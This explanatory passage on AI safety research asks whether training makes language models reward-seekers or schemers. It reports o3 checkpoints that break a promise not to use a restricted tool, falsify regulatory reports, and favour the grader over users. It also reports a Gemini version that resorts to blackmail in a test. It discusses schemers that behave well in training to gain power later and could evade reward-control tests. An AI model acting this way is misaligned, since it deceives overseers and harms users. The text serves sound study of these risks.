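$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

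The first term is how often the model uses $f$ when it believes the grader wants $f$ and the other authority does not. The second is how often it uses $f$ when it believes the reverse. If a model only writes more of any style that its documents discuss, both rates rise and the gap stays at zero. The preferences are in training documents instead of the prompt because a model may recognize a preference in the prompt as a test, or not believe it.

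The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union regulation. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three styles, tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader stayed small or changed comparatively little.

A more serious test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The researchers gave one copy documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

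| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. It became mostly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that such a model's good behavior may depend on what it expects the grader to reward. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

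The researchers also tried the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The average grader gap of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after it was trained to reward-hack. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less. The researchers had trained three other models to please one authority each: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favor of the authority it was trained to please.

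The gap in o3 may have grown because late checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, or because they absorbed the documents better. If a model gives weight $g$ to the grader and $d$ to the other authority, and $k$ measures how well it absorbs the documents, the gap is roughly $k(g - d)$, which grows with $k$ even if the weights never change. The flat gaps for the other authorities do not rule out better absorption, because those authorities may have had nearly equal weights, and then a larger $k$ would leave the gap near zero. Under either explanation, the late checkpoints gave the grader more weight than users or developers.

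The study also does not establish that inductive bias produced the reward-seeking. If the graders in the o3 run made exploitable mistakes, a reward-seeker would have received more reward than a model that followed its developers' intentions, and that alone would have led training to favor it. The measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

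### No such effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and found no such effect, as reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* The research institute Ai2 had released this open model's whole training pipeline, described in *Olmo 3*, so vigji could compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, one of which was trained with reinforcement learning for about three weeks longer. That model mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested. Recognizing a test is different from wanting to please the grader, but reward-seeking may also need more training than Olmo 3 received.

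Earlier training stages could matter too. In the same models, mentions of being tested rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers), and rose again during reinforcement learning. Preference training may have left Olmo 3 with few reward-seeking answers for reinforcement learning to build on. In Geodesic's toy model, a lower starting probability alone can change which motive prevails.

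Olmo's tasks may also have given reward-seeking little advantage, because the graders were hard to exploit or the tasks were too similar. In Meinke's model, reward-seeking would then die out. If the documents had little effect on Olmo's beliefs, the gap would be small whatever Olmo's motives were.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an Olmo model with 7 billion weights became misaligned as it learned to reward-hack during reinforcement learning. But the model had been fine-tuned on documents beforehand, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would have had the same effect.

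The result for Olmo 3 counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, but it does not refute the result for o3. Meinke wrote in December 2026 that models had become "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. To find out which differences matter, researchers would need to apply the same test to many checkpoints of a long, open training run and separately measure how well each checkpoint absorbed the documents.

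### Traits from supervised fine-tuning

Many traits may be in place before reinforcement learning begins. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that supervised fine-tuning caused many of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini, the company's main language model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) followed up on three traits of a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning: it expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly artificial test scenario.

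Removing training answers that showed the unwanted trait often worked surprisingly badly. Engels and Nanda traced the blackmail and the date confusion largely to the teacher model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. The researchers could not identify which features of the remaining answers passed on the traits.

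A teacher model can acquire a trait in reinforcement learning and pass it on through its answers to a new model during supervised fine-tuning. This makes it harder to say which stage created the trait. Engels and Nanda suggest using this route for good behavior, by first training it into the teacher.

Researchers can already predict some of the changes that preference training causes. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values became stronger in a small Olmo 3 model during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. They used the original model's internal activity on the preference data to predict, before training, how its values would change, and these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. However, the method predicts the average effect of a dataset, not which of two goals a model will learn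 when both fit the data equally well.

### Two effects of diverse training

In CoinRun and other small environments, training on more diverse levels made agents more likely to learn the intended goal. Meinke's model and Trait Selection Decomposition predict that diversity can instead make a proxy more likely to be learned. This prediction is compatible with the earlier results because the two concern different kinds of proxy.

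Suppose a scanner checks each of the parcel robot's deliveries and gives the reward. The robot might learn to follow lit lamps, to find the addressee, or to do whatever makes the scanner register a success. Each office has ten desks, and the lamp marks the right desk in the first office but a random one in the others. If training expands from the first office to ten offices, a lamp follower's average reward falls from 1 to 0.19, so training will tend to remove this goal. A robot with either of the other two goals would still get a reward of 1 in every office, as long as the scanner makes no mistakes.

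If the scanner accepts only the wrong desk in 2% of deliveries, a robot that looks for the addressee gets an average reward of 0.98, while one that satisfies the scanner can average 1. Adding more offices with the same scanner doesn't change this difference, but it gives the robot more practice at predicting the scanner, a skill that works in every office.

However, a general aim of doing what the user wants could transfer across environments just as well as an aim of pleasing the grader. Meinke's model doesn't represent this aim separately, because it counts everything other than reward-seeking as local skill. If both aims transfer, diverse training environments would remove narrow proxies. The choice between the two general aims would then depend on how common each was at the start, how easily the model could learn it, and whether the grader's mistakes gave one of them more reward.

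Minimax regret training, which concentrates on the levels where an agent does worst, would not solve the problem either. It computes regret from the reward, so a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly has no regret on any level. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about adding more kinds of training tasks. Training can penalize a reward-seeker when it misjudges the grader, but the reward-seeker may then learn to predict the grader better.

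Researchers could separate the two effects by varying the number of environments and the accuracy of the graders independently, while keeping total training fixed. They could then test each model for reward-seeking and for proxies tied to particular environments. If reward-seeking increased with the number of environments even when the graders made no mistakes, faulty rewards could not be the cause, and transfer would become a more likely explanation.

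## Arguments from inductive bias to goals, and the steps at which they can fail

Before researchers measured reward-seeking in language models, they used general claims about inductive bias to argue about which goals training would produce. Most of these arguments concern scheming, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later for some goal of its own. A schemer knows what its developers want and gives the right answers, so its behavior in training looks like that of a model with the intended goal.

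### Hubinger's argument from simplicity

The best-known version comes from a talk by Hubinger (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?* It assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Three kinds of model could do equally well: a model that has the intended goal itself, a model that tries to find out what its developers want and do it, and a schemer.
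2. Because they behave alike in training, inductive bias decides which of them training finds.
3. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so only their goals make one more complex than another.
4. A model with the intended goal has to store all its details, and a model that defers to its developers has to store a precise rule for identifying their wishes. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one.
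5. Training favors simpler models.
6. Training therefore favors schemers, especially if the intended goal is complicated.

Hubinger doesn't know how large this advantage is. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its probability, a 10-bit advantage gives the schemer odds of about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger thinks modest changes to training might overcome a 10-bit advantage, but that a 10,000-bit advantage might require a completely different kind of training.

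Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined the argument in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023) and found the advantage in premise 4 to be very small. A schemer has to understand what its developers want in order to imitate a model that wants the same thing. Both models therefore need parameters to represent the concept, and the schemer saves parameters only on the connection between the concept and its actions. Suppose a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can pick out any of them, so pointing to the intended goal should take at most about 50 parameters more than pointing to the simplest goal, which is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

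But extra complexity can use a tiny share of a model's capacity and still matter a great deal. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, 50 bits make it about $10^{15}$ times less likely. If complexity matters only because it uses parameters that could serve other purposes, 50 parameters in a trillion are negligible. So whether Carlsmith's number is reassuring depends on how training penalizes complexity.

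The argument also depends on what "simple" means. Hubinger means the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as computer code. Carlsmith prefers the number of parameters the network uses, because training has a limited supply of them. Some people call a model simple just because it is probable. This makes premise 5 true by definition, but premise 4 then needs new support, because a short description in English no longer shows that a goal is simple.

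Carlsmith also points out the strange prediction that if training strongly favors the simplest long-term goal and the order of learning doesn't matter, the learned goal need not have anything to do with training. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest goal. If concepts used often in training are easier to turn into goals, a goal related to training would be more likely, but so would the intended goal, which is among the concepts that training uses most.

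### Hubinger's argument from the order of learning

Hubinger gives a separate argument for the case where the result of training depends on the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, the model picks up rough proxies, such as "go right" in the coin game. It also learns about the world, and eventually learns that it is in training. It then knows more about what its developers want than its proxies capture.

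Gradient descent could fix the proxies bit by bit, with each correction improving performance less than the last. Or it could turn a proxy into a long-term goal, so that the model pursues coins it might collect after training ends. Such a model has a reason to use everything it knows about its developers' wishes, so its performance improves at once. The proxy then no longer affects performance, so training stops correcting it.

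The change to a long-term goal may be harder than this suggests. The model has to be able to plan that far ahead, and some proxies, such as "finish before time runs out", have no obvious long-term version. Gradient descent could also connect the model's actions directly to its knowledge of what the developers want. Hubinger thinks this second change is harder because the model would need a precise rule for identifying their wishes, but he does not measure either change.

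### Counting goals

A related argument counts goals instead of comparing their complexity. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote a version from Carlsmith's report:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
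4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize, though trained networks do. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit those examples, and almost none of them gets even half of the other sums right. Networks that fail to generalize also exist and aren't hard to reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%.

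The counting argument fails because it gives every possibility the same probability, which makes its answer depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, and 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius.

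The parcel robot with the stronger lamp signal has the same problem. It has two possible goals, so counting goals gives each a probability of 50%. Drawing its weights at random gave lamp followers a probability of 63% or over 99.9%, depending on how widely the weights varied.

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count programs, not functions. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A function that needs only 10 bits leaves 90 free, so $2^{90}$ programs compute it. Only $2^{40}$ programs compute a function that needs 60 bits. Under this count, simple functions dominate, so networks should generalize.

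This repairs the counting argument but makes it depend on how many bits each goal needs, as well as on the number of goals. Each extra bit halves a goal's probability, so ten extra bits per goal outweigh a thousandfold advantage in number. Suppose the intended goal needs 20 bits and there are 1,000 long-term goals that would each lead to scheming. If each of these needs 25 bits, together they are about 31 times as probable as the intended goal. If each needs 35 bits, the intended goal is about 33 times as probable as all of them together.

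Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their comparison of scheming to overfitting doesn't support a figure that low, because a network that has only memorized its training data fails on new examples from the same source, while a schemer would answer them correctly. So the success of deep learning is strong evidence against memorization but much weaker evidence against scheming.

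Belrose and Pope also argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. But whether a change is small depends on the features the network has learned. For example, adding "not" to a request barely changes the text, yet language models easily learn to respond differently. They also suggest that scheming requires chains of reasoning that are hard to fit into effectively shallow networks. This argument applies less to models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many steps.

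Carlsmith relies mainly on a weaker version of the counting argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so without more information we should take the possibility seriously. Belrose and Pope object that people could once have made the same argument about overfitting. They could have, but it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence against it. The weaker version is only a starting point for someone who knows little about inductive bias, and it carries less weight as evidence accumulates.

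### The cost of extra reasoning

Scheming also takes computation. A schemer has to work out that good behavior in training serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether it can safely stop behaving well. Carlsmith tries to compare this extra computation with the advantage of a simpler goal. If a network performs 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer needs ten of them to decide to behave well, it uses 0.1% of its computation on scheming. Under a deliberately generous estimate of how many parameters a concept like honesty takes up, leaving it out of the goal reduces the parameters needed by at most 0.0001% of a trillion. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

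These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a percentage of computation may affect training more or less than the same percentage of parameters. The free energy formula gives one way to compare them. Suppose the data must fix 50 more weights for the intended goal than for the schemer's goal, which makes the intended goal's local learning coefficient 25 higher. After a million examples, this gives the schemer an advantage of $25 \ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 345$. The schemer loses this advantage if its extra reasoning raises its loss by more than about 0.00035 per example. After a billion examples, an increase of about 0.0000005 is enough. If training follows the formula, then with enough data, even a tiny increase in loss from scheming outweighs a fixed advantage in simplicity.

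The extra reasoning could also carry no penalty if the model does it in parallel with its other work, or remembers its decision to behave well instead of making it again each time. Carlsmith says both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices, such as when to stop training.

Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but doubts that this will prevent scheming, because developers build larger models to allow more computation. Hubinger also cites double descent, in which error on new examples peaks at the smallest network that can fit the training data, and takes this to mean that favoring fast models leads to poor generalization. But linear regression has the same peak even though every linear model computes its answer in one step, so the peak doesn't show that favoring fast models harms generalization.

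Carlsmith also suggests that a model that cares directly about its tasks might do them better than a schemer would. He compares this to stacking bricks for a million years. Someone who loves the work might do it better than an equally smart person who does it only for money, because the first person develops many useful habits and tastes. Carlsmith considers this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

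### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which combines these considerations. In this model, a motive inside an AI system gains or loses influence during training for two kinds of reason. The first is selection by behavior, in which a motive gains influence if it leads to actions that training reinforces. The second is implicit priors, which cover everything else, such as how common pretraining has made the motive and how many weights it needs.

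Suppose a programming agent's reward depends on passing tests and on a reward model's score. If some tests are wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code will miss some reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later article on the same model, describes three groups of motives that could earn the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely linked to being selected by training, for its own sake.
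- Schemers want something that they can get only if training selects them, such as long-term power.
- Some agents have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and impressing the reward model in another.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and models with a patchwork of goals behave almost identically in training, so implicit priors decide which one training produces. Those priors conflict. A single goal that works everywhere may need fewer weights than a patchwork, but a patchwork may be faster. There are more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, but a schemer needs extra machinery for deciding when to stop seeking reward. Redwood Research suggests that this machinery might disappear if training never uses it, which would turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker.

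The intended goal can remain more common than reward-seeking even if it earns less reward. Suppose it earns 0.98 on average and reward-seeking earns 1, but the intended goal starts out 100 times as common. If we treat each motive as an answer with a fixed reward, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of reward-seeking relative to the intended goal by $e^{0.02/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.01, this factor is about 7, and the intended goal stays about 14 times as common. If $\beta$ is 0.002, the factor is about 22,000, and reward-seeking ends up about 220 times as common.

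Developers add another stage of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the result. For example, they could honestly offer the model control over its own reward and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker might accept, which would reveal its motive. A model that mainly wanted to be deployed would have a reason to refuse. Removing the reward-seekers could leave models whose motives are harder to detect.

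In a later clarification, Mallen stressed that the model leaves out how AI systems might change their own motives by reflecting on them, and said this could be the main influence. Motives could also change after deployment, for instance if many copies of a system share a memory.

### What the inference needs

To get from inductive bias to a prediction about a model's behavior, an argument has to complete four steps:

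1. Identify the bias of the training process that developers actually use.
2. Rank the possible goals under that bias, according to how the network represents them and not how long they are in English.
3. Show that the ranking holds for a pretrained model and for the order of its training stages.
4. Show that the goal ranked highest will govern behavior after a distribution shift.

The table shows how far each argument gets.

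| Argument | Bias | Ranking of goals | Pretraining and order | Behavior after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemers have simpler goals | Assumes a preference for short programs | Intuitive | Treats order in a separate argument | Assumes the goal persists |
| Most goals lead to scheming | Assumes equal probabilities | Counts goals without their costs | Leaves both out | Assumes the goal persists |
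| Networks avoid sharp changes | Has evidence for some networks | Does not measure goals | Leaves both out | Assumes that scheming needs a sharp change |
| Scheming takes extra reasoning | Does not know the strength | Rough estimate | Leaves both out | Does not predict it |
| Behavioral selection | Knows the reward but only lists the priors | Leaves the three groups unranked | Includes pretraining, without numbers, but leaves out order | Makes a separate prediction for each group |

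**The bias.** Nobody has established the overall bias of large language model training. Experiments support a preference for simple functions in small networks, but the evidence for Adam is mixed, and reinforcement learning adds its own effects. In Geodesic's toy model, for example, the more common of two equally rewarded motives prevails whether or not it is simpler. The plain counting argument fails at this step because it assumes equal probabilities, which trained networks contradict.

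**The ranking.** A rule's complexity can differ between networks. Storing the lamp's weight as a square halved the complexity of "ignore the lamp" without changing the robot's behavior. Hubinger's premise that a schemer can have a very simple goal therefore needs to be tested by measuring complexity in a particular kind of network. Soligo and colleagues did this for good and bad advice, but no one appears to have done it for a schemer and a model with the intended goal.

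**Pretraining and order.** In experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, more pretraining turned a preference for surface features into one for grammatical features. Hubinger's simplicity argument accounts for the knowledge a model gains from pretraining but not the tendencies. For example, a model that has read about many helpful people may already be inclined to help. The order of learning and chance can also matter. Some of the grammar networks learned the correct rule and others the simpler one, even with the same mixture of training sentences. The behavioral selection model counts pretraining among its implicit priors but does not capture order, because it describes a single training episode rather than a long chain of updates that each depend on earlier ones.

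**Behavior after a shift.** The arguments about schemers are stronger at this step than at the earlier ones. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so we could predict that a schemer will seek power without knowing its goal. A reward-seeker is harder to predict. If no one is grading it after deployment, it might act as though it were still in training, or it might look for another source of reward. Redwood Research considers this unclear.

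### One goal or many tendencies

Hubinger's argument treats a model as a planner that stores its goal separately, so the goal can change without changing the planner. Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They think a model learns many habits that depend on the situation, and that people say it has a goal when a goal summarizes its behavior well. They add that networks usually perform better when training adapts the whole network to its tasks than when the network keeps a general planner that could serve any goal.

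Even a system with an explicit internal objective may pursue it in unexpected ways. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough suggestions, the system might choose a plan in which staff keep cleaning the room and never operate, because the classifier gives that plan an extreme score. The system would be unlikely to produce a plot to stop lawsuits everywhere, because nothing in the classifier's training would lead it to score such a plot highest.

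Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. One proposed measure is how well we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it is pursuing a certain goal. If a mouse wants cheese but its maze contains none, every path is equally good, so we can't infer its goal from its choices. Even when there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal often doesn't change the behavior researchers observe.

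Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals are visible inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only classified points, and networks can do the same task with very different weights. Measuring internal activity has worked better. Mini and colleagues, for example, found channels in a maze-solving agent that track the cheese's location. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

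What an argument from inductive bias loses depends on which of these views is right:

- If a model has one goal and a separate planner, ranking the possible goals could be enough to predict its behavior wherever it can plan well.
- If it has many tendencies, someone has to rank them for each kind of situation and also predict how they combine in a new one. Hubinger's third premise fails, because the models no longer differ only in their goals, and the counting argument has no clear list of goals to count.
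- If there is no objective fact about a model's goal, predictions about its behavior can still be right or wrong, and researchers can still test them.

The evidence so far shows both mixtures of tendencies and something more general. The maze agent combined a tendency to go to the corner with a tendency to go to the cheese, but the late o3 checkpoints favored the grader in both programming tasks and a test of honesty. A preference that appears in such different situations is more like a single goal, although it could coexist with other tendencies.

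### The grader or the user

How many more bits a network needs to learn a goal depends on what it has already learned, even for goals that are equally short in English, such as "do what the grader rewards" and "do what the user wants". To use invented numbers, suppose it takes 600 bits to learn what users want and 300 bits to learn what an automatic grader rewards. Connecting either concept to the model's actions takes another 10 bits, or 2 if earlier training has already made most of the connection.

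| What the model already has | Cost of following the user | Cost of following the grader | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 610 | 310 | Grader |
| The concept of what users want | 10 | 310 | User |
| Both concepts | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| Both concepts and a habit of helping users | 2 | 10 | User |
| Both concepts and a habit of predicting the grader | 10 | 2 | Grader |

The ranking changes from row to row although the two rules stay the same. In the last two rows, the model also has the same concepts, and only its habits from earlier training differ. If each bit halves the probability, the 8-bit difference gives odds of 256 to 1, in favor of the user in one case and the grader in the other.

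The kind of grader also matters. A human grader who tries to judge what users want, but makes systematic mistakes, may be harder to represent than the users' wishes. If the mistakes take 50 bits to describe, following this grader takes 660 bits to describe from scratch, compared with 610 for following the user.

Grading mistakes can then reverse the ranking. Suppose the automatic grader is wrong on 2% of tasks, and each mistake counts 5 bits against the user rule, an average of 0.1 bits per task. If training weighs rules as described in the compression account by Marty and colleagues, an 8-bit advantage for the user rule disappears after 80 tasks, and a 300-bit advantage after 3,000. If the grader makes no mistakes, either advantage lasts however long training continues.

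Researchers could replace the invented numbers with estimates by applying Marty and colleagues' method to copies of a pretrained language model. The tasks would be ones where either only the user's wishes or only the grader's preferences predict the reward. Repeating this after each stage of training would show when the ranking changes. Researchers could then test whether the ranking predicts how the copies behave on new tasks where the user and grader disagree.
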